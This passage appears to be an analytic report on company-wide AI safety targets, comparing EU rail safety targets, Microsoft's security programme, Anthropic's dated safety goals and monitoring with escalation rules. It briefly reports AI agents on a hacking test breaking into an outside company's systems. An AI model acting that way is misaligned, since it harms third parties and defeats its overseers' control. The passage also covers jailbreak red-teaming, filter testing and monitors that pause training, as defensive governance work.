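The common target for each group is the highest national reference value in the EU or ten times the European average, whichever is lower, so it constrains only the very worst performers. For most countries the national value is the effective limit, and they can meet it by staying about as safe as they used to be.

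ERA's *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2025) applied this method to data from 2019 to 2023 for Norway and the 25 EU members with railways. It was the sixteenth such assessment and the fourteenth to use the second set of targets and reference values.

### How plans go wrong

A team can make its plan look more ambitious by understating its baseline. If the coding agent team had reported a baseline of 97% instead of 98.8%, its plan would seem to remove about nine-tenths of the missed attacks, when it would really remove under three-quarters. The Commission found "unjustified adjustments" in the 2019 baseline that Greece used to show how its costs had changed, and Greece corrected them in its revised plan. At an AI company, the people who run the final test should also measure the baseline, using attacks of similar difficulty.

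A common target can also put a team with a good baseline at a disadvantage. Greece's cost per unit of traffic is due to rise by 1.6% a year, while the common target is a fall of 1.2%. The Commission accepted this partly because Greece started 45% below the average of comparable countries and its costs were still falling over the longer term. A product team that is already much safer than the others may deserve similar treatment, as long as the company's total stays within its tolerance.

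Plans can also fall short of the company's target when added together. Suppose the chat app and coding agent teams each plan to use their full allowance of 0.008, and the business service team, which has an allowance of 0.004, expects to stop only 99.2% of attacks. The service would then let through 0.0064 attacks a year, bringing the company's total to 0.0224, while the allowances add up to 0.02. Each manager might consider a plan close enough, so somebody has to add up the plans before approving any of them. Plans that add up to the target can still fail. If each of the three has an independent 80% chance of success, there is only a 51% chance that all of them succeed.

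Exceptions tend to become permanent because renewing one is easier than doing the work. The forty business customers will still be awkward to move in December, and another three months will seem harmless. Ten exceptions of that size would let through about 0.014 attacks a year, 70% of the whole company's tolerance. Each exception should have an end date and count against the team's allowance, and renewing it should require approval from someone more senior than whoever first granted it.

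Teams sometimes have good reasons to reopen a plan. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that existing frameworks often treat objective-setting as an early planning task but also recommend constant refinement. A company can avoid constant renegotiation by agreeing in advance on what justifies a change. In the Single European Sky, for example, a country may request new targets if a year's traffic differs from the forecast by at least 10%. Eurocontrol, a separate organisation, records the traffic, so a country can't reopen its plan just because it is behind. For the coding agent, the equivalent might be a large change in the number of attempted attacks, as counted by the misuse-prevention team.

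Another fault is what economists call the *ratchet effect*, in which people hold back because good performance this year leads to a harder target next year. In 1957, Joseph Berliner described how Soviet factory managers found it safer to exceed their plan only slightly, since a manager who greatly exceeded it could expect a higher one the following year. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, saw machinists limit their output because they expected management to cut their pay per piece otherwise.

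Suppose the coding agent team does better than its plan and stops 99.9% of attacks. If leadership makes 99.9% the new minimum, the team loses its margin and has a reason to aim for only 99.7% next time and hold back further improvements. Leadership can avoid this by continuing to base the target on the company's risk tolerance and the danger of the model, rather than on the team's results. If the next model is twice as useful to attackers, the target rises to 99.83%, which a team that stops 99.9% already meets because of its earlier work.

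The rail scheme largely avoids the ratchet by keeping its reference values fixed for long periods, so a country that improves doesn't face a stricter ceiling the next year. But a railway can then lose much of its improvement before it exceeds an old value.

### What an AI company cannot copy

The timetable is the least suitable part, because a developer that releases a model every few months can't spend 16 months agreeing on a plan. It could complete a first round in two or three weeks if it reviewed only the parts that had changed, and it could hold back the affected product until leadership approved the plan.

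Reference values based on past performance don't suit AI because the technology changes too quickly. A railway that is as safe as it was ten years ago carries much the same danger, but an AI product whose filters are as good as last year's may be twice as dangerous because the model behind them has become more capable. The worst AI harms also have no past record from which to calculate a ceiling.

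National reference values also let some countries remain less safe than others for years. This is tolerable when an accident on one country's railway poses little danger to passengers in another. But when several teams store copies of the same model, a lower standard for one exposes the whole company to theft of that model.

The Commission is also more independent of the countries it reviews than a company's reviewers are of its product teams, and it publishes its decisions. Inside a company, the reviewer and the product head may report to the same chief executive and hold shares in the same business. A company can give its reviewers a direct line to the board, but they remain its employees. However, a chief executive, unlike the Commission, can move engineers between teams on the day a plan turns out to need them.

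## Microsoft's company-wide security objectives

Microsoft has set common security targets for all its engineering divisions and has published figures on them since September 2024. Its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) covers cybersecurity, including who can sign in, what they can access and how quickly the company fixes flaws. None of its objectives concerns an AI model's outputs or actions. The programme is still informative because Microsoft develops AI models that an intruder could steal, and because its divisions, like the teams in the hacking example, have different managers and deadlines.

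### Two break-ins

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, after a China-based group broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and accessed US government emails, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. The group had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to issue the digital tokens that prove a user has signed in, and used it to forge tokens. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated and called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*.

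In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had accessed some of its corporate email accounts. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* explains that the group got in through an old test account without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Like the stray copies in the stolen-weights example, this leftover account let an attacker get around better-protected systems.

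Microsoft expanded the programme in May 2024, citing both attacks. It said security would now come before all other product features.

### Six pillars and 28 objectives

Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) groups the objectives under six "pillars", or areas of work. Several objectives concern tenants, which are separate sections of Microsoft's cloud with their own accounts and settings. Customers have tenants, and Microsoft has many of its own.

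| Pillar | Objectives | One of them, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and secrets | 7 | Give 100% of user accounts phishing-resistant authentication |
| Tenants and production systems | 6 | Remove 100% of the routes by which an intruder could use one identity to move between tenants |
| Networks | 3 | Isolate 100% of production environments from one another |
| Engineering systems | 5 | List 100% of the software used to build and run products |
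| Monitoring and detection | 4 | Keep 100% of security logs for at least two years |
| Response and repair | 3 | Fix severe cloud vulnerabilities faster |

Eighteen of the 28 objectives use the figure 100%. This sets the same minimum for every division, which suits a hazard like break-ins. Most of the others, such as fixing vulnerabilities faster, have no stated level. The list has no deadlines, so an outsider can see that an objective is unfinished but can't tell whether it is late.

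Microsoft uses OKRs to measure compliance with the standards behind these objectives. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) says the company is working towards 100% on every standard but will in many cases "never achieve 100%", because the amount of work changes as new accounts and servers appear every day. The objectives therefore fall between Google's committed and aspirational OKRs.

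### Who answers for each division

Microsoft's chief information security officer (CISO), Igor Tsyganskiy, has a deputy for each engineering division and for each main security function. In September 2024, the deputies covered 13 areas, including AI, Azure, Gaming and Identity. Deputies for security functions report to Tsyganskiy. Deputies for divisions report into their own division, which puts them close to the products but under managers who also have to ship those products.

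The Cybersecurity Governance Council, which consists of the CISO and the deputies, partly makes up for this. Its members are jointly responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, and they set priorities with SFI's engineering leaders. By April 2025, all 14 deputies had listed and ranked the risks in their areas, and by July 2026 Microsoft had a central risk register. In November 2025, the council added deputy functions for suppliers, for internal business operations and for compliance with EU cybersecurity law.

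Each pillar also has leaders who work across the divisions. Engineering executives meet weekly and monthly with managers at every level to discuss the details. In 2024, senior leaders, whose pay depends partly on security, reviewed progress every week, and the board reviewed it every quarter. The April 2025 report described the senior leaders' reviews as "biweekly", according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025).

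### From an objective to a team's work

More than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers work on Microsoft's products, so the company can't negotiate every detail with every team. It writes a standard and enforces it in three ways. Templates make new projects comply from the beginning ("Start Right"), automatic checks keep them compliant ("Stay Right"), and an inventory shows which older systems still need work ("Get Right"). Managers follow the results on dashboards.

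One of the standards concerns client secrets, the password-like strings that programs use to sign in to other programs. Developers can leak them by pasting them into code. Microsoft wanted teams to switch to managed identities, which are credentials that the cloud platform creates and renews by itself. Microsoft's *Protect identities and secrets* describes how it did this:

1. It identified every type of resource that used or required secrets.
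2. It set a standard that these resources must move to managed identities.
3. It gave every team a list of things to do, with a guide for each type of resource.
4. It added support for policies that block new resources with client secrets.
5. It tracked adoption across the company and went over the obstacles with the leaders of each organisation.

Teams had less say in this requirement than they would in the back-and-forth of catchball. They could raise obstacles, but the requirement was the same for every team. A uniform requirement is reasonable when one solution works nearly everywhere and a central team can build most of it.

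Microsoft found that developers tend to work around security requirements that slow them down, so it wants each standard to save them effort as well. It also surveys its engineers' attitudes to security, which improved by nine points between early 2024 and November 2025. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* treats these attitudes as a leading indicator of whether people will keep using a control or bypass it.

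Measurement also depends on the inventories, because a division can't report that 98% of its servers are compliant without knowing how many it has. By November 2025, Microsoft's tools recorded about 80% of software assets as they were created and the rest within 24 hours.

### Progress from April 2025 to July 2026

Microsoft first sorted the objectives by progress in its April 2025 report, and did so again in its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

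| Report | At target state | Near completion | Significant progress | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | None reported | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | None reported | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| July 2026 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

Microsoft first reported finished objectives more than two years after it published the list. The changes between reports could also reflect very little movement between categories. If no objective slipped back, one objective moving up a category would explain the difference between April and November 2025, and five such moves would explain the difference between November 2025 and July 2026. However, Microsoft can make a lot of progress on an objective without its category changing. Microsoft's summaries don't define "significant progress" or identify the three finished objectives, so an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft finished the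 most important ones or the easiest.

The objectives have also changed somewhat. Microsoft's online documentation for the November 2025 report lists 29 objectives, while the report lists 28. The extra one is about wider use of a particular network barrier. The documentation also omits "100%" from the objectives, so "100% of user accounts" becomes "user accounts", and warns that objectives might change as threats change. The July 2026 summary doesn't give a total number of objectives.

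An extra objective makes the programme more demanding, but an objective is easier to declare finished once its number has been removed. Microsoft may have changed the wording only for brevity. Even so, a company that wants outsiders to follow its progress should keep the original wording next to the new wording and explain the change.

### What the July 2026 figures measure

The figures in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) are easier to interpret when sorted into effort (the work a company does), coverage (the share of its systems with a given protection) and outcome (how much harm occurs).

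| July 2026 figure | Kind | Closest earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.97% of user and device pairs have phishing-resistant authentication | Coverage | 99.6% of employees and devices, November 2025 |
| 98.7% isolation of credentials across boundaries | Coverage | About 98%, November 2025; about 94%, April 2025 |
| 83% of pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | Coverage | About 89% on a different measure, November 2025 |
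| 1.4 million unused apps removed | Effort | 730,000, May 2024 |
| Over 550,000 serious open-source vulnerabilities fixed | Effort | None |

With phishing-resistant authentication, an attacker can't sign in using only a password that an employee typed into a fake website. At 99.97%, 30 out of every 100,000 user and device pairs lack this protection, compared with 400 at 99.6%. That is a large improvement if the two figures count the same thing. The April 2025 figure, 92%, isn't comparable because it covered only employees' productivity accounts. It's also unclear whether counting pairs would include a forgotten test account like the one Midnight Blizzard used, since no employee may be using it on any device.

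Some credentials could let an intruder move from one tenant into another, and the credential isolation series tracks how many of these Microsoft has protected. Its definition appears to have stayed the same, so it is the most useful of the three series. The unprotected share fell from about 6% to 2% in seven months, then to 1.3% over the next eight. Progress may have slowed because the easy cases had already been fixed.

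A pipeline is the automated process that turns source code into a finished product, often using packages of code written by other people. An attacker who plants a malicious package in a public collection can get into every product that downloads it. At 83%, about one pipeline in six lacks this block. The earlier 89% instead measured how much of the network isolation that blocks direct access to public collections was complete, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether Microsoft made progress or went backwards.

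One older indicator, the share of cloud vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes within its new, shorter time limit, comes closer to measuring performance. It was 73% in April 2025 and 72% in November. Microsoft extended the programme to more vulnerabilities over that period, so it may have fixed more of them on time even though the share didn't improve.

Effort is the hardest of the three to connect to safety. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the programme involved the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time and calls it the largest cybersecurity effort in digital history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* was sceptical of an earlier version of this claim because Microsoft hadn't halted product development. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how well the programme works.

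### Who checks the figures

The figures in these summaries are for the whole company, with no separate results for Azure, Windows or Gaming. The 98.7% figure for credential isolation could mean that every division is close to that level, or that most have finished and one is far behind. The deputies can presumably tell which is true from their dashboards, but customers and investors can't tell from the summaries.

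Microsoft says its metrics undergo "serious validation and verification" internally before publication, but it doesn't name an outside auditor. Internal checks can catch honest mistakes, but the company still chooses which figures to publish and how to define them.

Outside researchers do test Microsoft's systems, and the company pays them "bounties" for reporting flaws. In the latest year it awarded more than $20 million to 562 people, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. The increase doesn't show whether the products became more or less safe, because more people were looking and Microsoft had begun paying for kinds of flaws it previously excluded, which brought in more than 300 additional reports. Each report gives Microsoft a chance to fix a flaw before an attacker uses it, but the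 researchers don't check whether the 98.7% figure is correct.

### Whether breaches have become rarer

The July 2026 summary includes no count of break-ins or measure of the damage they did. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because Microsoft has become better at looking for break-ins, going from more than 250 automatic detections in November 2025 to more than 350 in July 2026. Microsoft also says that when it closes one path, attackers move to the next.

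There is better evidence that Microsoft has made the two original attacks harder to repeat. It moved the signing keys for its main identity services into hardware that protects them from theft, and now replaces the keys automatically. By May 2024, it had also turned on multifactor authentication by default in more than a million of its own tenants, including test tenants like the one Midnight Blizzard entered.

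Other kinds of attack have continued. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations that ran SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on their own servers. They used flaws that Microsoft's first patches hadn't fully fixed. Better sign-in security for Microsoft's employees wouldn't have protected those customers.

The same month, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's tenant. An old Microsoft interface did not properly check which tenant a token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and said it had found no sign of abuse. Three months earlier, the company had reported that a single standard, hardened piece of software was checking 90% of the identity tokens for its own apps. That figure offers limited reassurance if the other 10% can include a flaw this serious.

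Practical 365's *Practical Protection* says it is difficult to tell from the outside whether SFI is working, and that still seems right. The published record supports the claim that Microsoft has extended several important protections to most of the company. It doesn't show how many break-ins those protections prevented, because nobody knows how many would have happened without them. Microsoft could make SFI easier to judge by publishing serious incidents under a fixed definition and naming the objective that should have prevented each one.

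### Targets for model behaviour

SFI extends to the people who build AI. Microsoft has a deputy CISO for AI, and it reported in April 2025 that AI development now includes security and safety reviews led by its Artificial Generative Intelligence Safety and Security Organization. A required review ensures that someone looks at a system, but doesn't by itself set how safe the system has to be.

Microsoft sets rules for how its AI systems should behave through a separate responsible AI programme. The 2022 version of its Responsible AI Standard has 17 goals, under headings such as fairness and reliability. Teams across the company must assess how a system could affect people and set their own criteria for releasing it, so the numbers vary between systems. The standard has no company-wide figure comparable to SFI's, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that any Microsoft model may answer.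 Microsoft also has a safety framework for the most severe risks, which is one of the frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compared.

Some of this difference is justified. Whether a sign-in method resists phishing doesn't depend on which division uses it, but a wrong answer from a medical tool can do far more harm than one from a game character. A single error-rate target for both would be too strict for the game or too loose for the medical tool.

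Coverage targets would be easier to share. Microsoft could report the percentage of its AI products that passed a safety review before release, or the percentage of requests that go through a misuse filter, much as it now does for sign-ins. A figure of 99.97% would mean that the filter ran on almost every request, but testers would still need to measure how many attacks it stops.

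## Anthropic's dated public safety goals

Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic puts a date on each of its public safety goals. It lists them in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The list is shorter than Microsoft's and has covered model behaviour as well as security. The goals come under four headings: security (theft of models and tampering with them), safeguards (misuse), alignment (whether models behave as Anthropic intends) and policy (proposals to governments).

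The roadmap began with eight goals, almost all of them milestone goals, and five are no longer on it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the old wording of those five alongside their outcomes, which Microsoft doesn't do for its objectives.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Due | Anthropic's confidence | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed, then replaced with goals for two projects |
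| Write a report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Completed |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Completed |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Retired |
| Build world-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed |

### Why the goals are public

Anthropic says its main reason for setting public goals is to coordinate work across departments and reporting lines. The company hopes that a public goal will act as a "forcing function" that makes shared work hard to put off. It also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals.

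Anthropic's earlier work on jailbreaks shows why coordination is hard. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Earlier versions of the policy required strong protection against jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and Anthropic built filters to block them. Engineers had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and make sure partners selling the model ran the same filters. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, credits the published requirement with getting busy people in all these departments to help.

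All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the unredacted roadmap. The public version leaves out details that could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker.

### Automated attacks on the company's own filters

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders a "bug bounty" for jailbreaks that got past its filters. In February it set out to build an internal red-teaming method, covering both chemical and biological weapons, that would be at least as good as all the bounty hunters combined. The test of success was a report on "whether our internal findings are more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings".

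Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It compared its automated system with the bounty hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of filters, or 24 comparisons in total. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

This is a strong result. The 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because a trick that beats one generation of filters may also beat the next. But even if they amounted to only eight independent ones, a system no better than the best human would win all eight less than 1% of the time.

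The evidence is still narrower than the goal. The bounties in the comparison tested only the biological weapons filters. Comparing the best entries also doesn't show whether the system finds as many different kinds of jailbreak as hundreds of people would. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial overall, but as of October it had not yet published the detailed comparison.

The goal also did not specify how well the filters themselves had to work. A better attack tool helps the misuse-prevention team find weaknesses in the filters sooner, but customers are safer only once the team has fixed them.

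### A trial of extreme security

Anthropic thinks the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. By early April it had chosen two moonshot projects to prepare for this. One was a small-scale trial of how its work would change under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". The first phase was due on 15 May and would count as a success if it produced "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines".

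Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it wanted to use the resources for its broader goal of improving security throughout the company, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two.

In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory, built prototype environments to find out how much the extra security would reduce productivity, and begun using some of the controls. It had not focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". The archive nevertheless lists the goal as "Completed September 30, 2026".

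Most of this is fair by the test for the first phase. The inventory exists, and working prototypes go further than the test required. Anthropic doesn't say whether it finished the analysis of timelines. The lack of physical controls isn't strictly a missed target, because they belonged to the wider project, but an isolated network gives much less protection if an intruder can walk in and plug a disk into a server. "Mostly completed, four and a half months late" would describe the result better than "completed".

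The delay may have done little harm. After the trial, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", so the work seems to have reduced its doubts about using such environments.

The other moonshot project was a way to sign a model's outputs so that Anthropic can check which weights produced them. Without such a check, an intruder could secretly alter a model after training. Anthropic called the project "provable inference" and aimed to build a prototype by 30 September. It built one that works on live traffic, and related signing of its internal traffic has revealed one harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it wants high assurance but no longer insists on one method of achieving it. The prototype meets the original goal if it reliably ties outputs to one set of weights, but Anthropic hasn't said how reliable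 it is.

### A report that led to no new goal

Some of Anthropic's customers have "zero data retention", so the company doesn't keep their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. The hypothetical developer whose chat team deleted conversations before anyone could review them faced the same conflict.

Anthropic's goal was to write a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Within six weeks of finishing, it would "publish a new goal related to this or announce that we aren't doing so". Staff finished the report on 29 March, three days early. On 5 May, within the six weeks, Anthropic announced that it would not set a new goal.

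Anthropic therefore passed its own test. But in the summary at the top of the same goal, it had promised to "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the analysis, and it did not do so. The company explained that it was already working on a major project to improve retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. That may well be true, but without a new goal, outsiders have no date by which to expect a result and no way to tell whether the report changed anything.

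### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants its Claude models to have. The goal of upholding it had several parts, each with its own test, all due by 1 October 2026.

| What Anthropic set out to do | What it reported on 19 October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution "in sync with what we use internally" | Done |
| Check "a representative sample" of post-training data and rewards against the Constitution | Done at first, then no longer done routinely |
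| Use interpretability (methods that look inside a model) to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" | Now an important part of its assessments |
| "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | Done, but less extensively than intended |

In July, Anthropic made the goal in the first row slightly easier to meet and called the change a clarification. It had given itself 90 days from an internal update of the Constitution to publish the new text. The 90 days now start later, when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company.

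Anthropic stopped the routine check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later check on another sample also found nothing. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, but the goal covered only serious inconsistencies "that Claude itself can detect", so the checks would have missed any flaw that Claude cannot recognise.

The clearest shortfall is in the last row. Researchers can red-team an alignment argument by deliberately training a misaligned model and checking whether their assessment catches it. An assessment that has never caught a misaligned model gives only weak evidence that the current model is aligned. Anthropic says it did less of this testing than it had planned.

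Anthropic had "high confidence" in the parts of the assessment work that didn't involve interpretability, which seems to include most of this red-teaming, and only moderate confidence in the interpretability work. The interpretability work apparently went better. The automated attack system, another moderate-confidence goal, was early. A handful of goals is too few to judge how well Anthropic forecasts its own work, but stating confidence levels at least makes such a check possible, and percentages would make it more precise.

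Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its due date, saying it wanted to think about which alignment goals are most effective. It still plans to keep the public Constitution up to date. The roadmap now has no dated goal under alignment, although Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic does not describe any goal as missed in the 12 entries of the roadmap's log, including the entry for this one.

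### The current goals

As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic had logged no changes since 19 October. Five goals remain.

| Goal | Due | What Anthropic plans to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Build a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyber attacks on some products |
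| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats in them |
| Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one |
| "Leveling up across the board" | 1 July 2027 | Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements |

Anthropic added both policy goals in October to replace the roadmap for policymakers. It also extended the "leveling up" goal to cover the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, both of which matter more as it builds its own data centres. A copy of the roadmap from May has the same due date, so Anthropic made the goal more demanding without allowing more time.

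Some of the goals are worded loosely enough to be graded generously. The full title of the monitoring goal begins "Moving toward", so Anthropic could meet it without getting close to complete records. A "strong majority" of security improvements could leave out the one needed to prevent a theft. The goal of writing a framework on pace is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic could also meet it by explaining why it didn't write one.

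The public goals also don't show how Anthropic divides the work. To keep complete records of AI development, the pretraining and post-training teams would probably have to log their work, the infrastructure team would store the logs, and the security team would act on what the AI finds. Anthropic doesn't publish plans for these teams, though it may have them internally. The postponement in May is a rare public example of a trade-off between goals. Anthropic said which goal lost resources and which gained them, but not how many people moved.

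Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. The company could still change its technical approach, but it would be harder to leave a goal without enough resources.

### Risk Reports and outside review

The roadmap covers Anthropic's plans. The company's Risk Reports, which also began with version 3, assess how dangerous its models are with their current protections. Each report covers all its publicly released models, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks in certain areas, such as sabotage by the model itself.

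Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, requires each Risk Report to discuss changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals". Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, spent less than a page on roadmap progress, as one would expect when the roadmap had only just appeared. The October changes came after the August 2026 report, so a later one will have to cover them. That report will show whether Anthropic describes the unfinished red-teaming as a failure to meet a goal.

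The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The board and the trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions.

The policy doesn't require outside review of a report until a model crosses the automated-research threshold, unless the trust asks for one. The trust gained that power in April 2026, and it must also approve the reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the reasoning about risk, whether the report contains enough information and whether the redactions are justified. Since the report must cover missed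 goals, a reviewer could also challenge Anthropic's account of them, but the policy doesn't call for a separate grade on the roadmap.

Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require outside review but that it was running pilots. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That check could presumably show whether Anthropic published its roadmap and updates. It doesn't assess outcomes, so it wouldn't show whether the security trial was correctly labeled "completed".

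Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to doubt the reports. He found that the August report disclosed a lot of new information, some of it "rather alarming", that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

### Goals instead of promises

Earlier versions of the policy tied each level of capability to protections that Anthropic said it would put in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the implied pledge to pause and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now an industry recommendation. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic's own plan consists largely of roadmap work, such as the moonshot projects and the central records.

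Anthropic's main argument for this is that the total danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic says that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also cites research from RAND, an American think tank, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

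Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now. It also promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a model past the automated-research threshold and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would end once Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. A company can also pause without having promised to, as OpenAI did for 11 days in September.

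In February's version of the policy, Mowshowitz saw a plan of action with almost nothing that binds the company. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he makes several objections:

- Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself.
- The policy has no compulsory gate before a release.
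- Without a promise to pause, Anthropic may not keep itself practically able to pause.
- The goals for automated research deal with theft, misuse and bad behaviour, but not with the central danger that AI could improve itself faster than anyone can control.

He finds some good details in the roadmap, and he accepts that a company can have loose goals alongside firm commitments. But he objects that Anthropic can rewrite the commitments too. He also asks whether the company avoids the word "commitment" because of laws such as California's SB 53, which covers developers' published safety frameworks.

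In defence of the change, Karnofsky argues that the old requirements distorted safety work. Anthropic had based them on what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could meet them in time. He thought models might soon reach a level at which the policy required protection against state attackers, and he saw no realistic way to provide it without pausing, possibly for years. That left staff to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. It also strengthened the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, although he doesn't think staff gave in to it.

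He also worries that the old focus on preventing weight theft drew attention from ordinary security, which "leveling up" is meant to improve. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews is a strong enough reason to meet them. He concedes that it is an open question whether the roadmap will motivate people as much as the old requirements did.

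The first eight months give each side some support. Anthropic built working prototypes of two difficult security projects and an attack system that outperformed its bounty hunters, although outsiders can't tell whether it would have built them without public goals. But physical controls and thorough red-teaming of alignment arguments fell short of the original plans, and Anthropic didn't label either one a miss in its log or archive. Anthropic could stay free to change its plans, as Karnofsky argues it should, and still let the trust decide whether each goal was completed, missed or dropped instead of grading itself.

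## How progress is monitored and what happens when a target is missed

The coding agent team in the hacking example must show by 30 September that its safeguards stop 99.67% of attacks. The company needs a way to notice before then if the work is going wrong. It should also decide early what will happen to the product if the team misses its target, because in late September everyone involved will have a reason to interpret a bad result generously.

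### From a measurement to a decision

| Step | Who does it | Coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | Software | Every night, a program counts the commands that ran without passing through the filter |
| Validate them | Someone outside the team | Each month, a risk analyst reruns 200 test attacks and compares the results |
| Review them | The risk owner and the heads of the teams involved | A monthly meeting looks at the trend and at late deliveries |
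| Escalate | Software, at a preset threshold | If the logs from infrastructure are two weeks late, the executive over both teams gets a message that day |
| Decide | Someone who can move staff or restrict the product | The executive has two working days, after which restrictions start by default |
| Record | The risk function | The figure, the decision, who made it and why |

Automatic collection only helps if it covers the right systems. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was employees' use of its best models and its largest reinforcement learning (RL) runs. It didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then extended its monitoring.

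OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all get an urgent alert. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

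The best feature of this rule is that doubt leads to a pause, but someone has to be available to act on it. In September, OpenAI proposed that a training job should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. By November, its research jobs stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. A company can use the same kind of default for slower decisions, as with the two-day limit in the table.

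### Who should hold each role

Banks and insurers often divide these roles using the *three lines model*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI developers.

- The first line is the operating teams. The head of the coding agent product owns the work and reports on it.
- The second line is the risk function, which writes the counting rules, validates the figures and challenges the team's explanations.
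- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It wouldn't measure the filter itself, but it would check that the analyst really reran the 200 attacks and that each escalation led to a decision.

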